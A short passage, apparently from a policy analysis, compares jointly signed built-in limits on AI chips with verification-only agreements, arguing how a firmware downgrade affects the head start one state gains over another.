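Joint signing protects B from having its chips switched off, but it also lengthens the head start that A gets from one working downgrade. Under an agreement that only verifies, B can lift its own limits the day it detects a version-7 signature, but if the limits are built in and both states must sign to change them, B's chips stay limited until A agrees to release them or B finds a way around them. Unless a state fears that a rival could win within hours of cheating, it would probably do better with attested minimum versions and no built-in lock.
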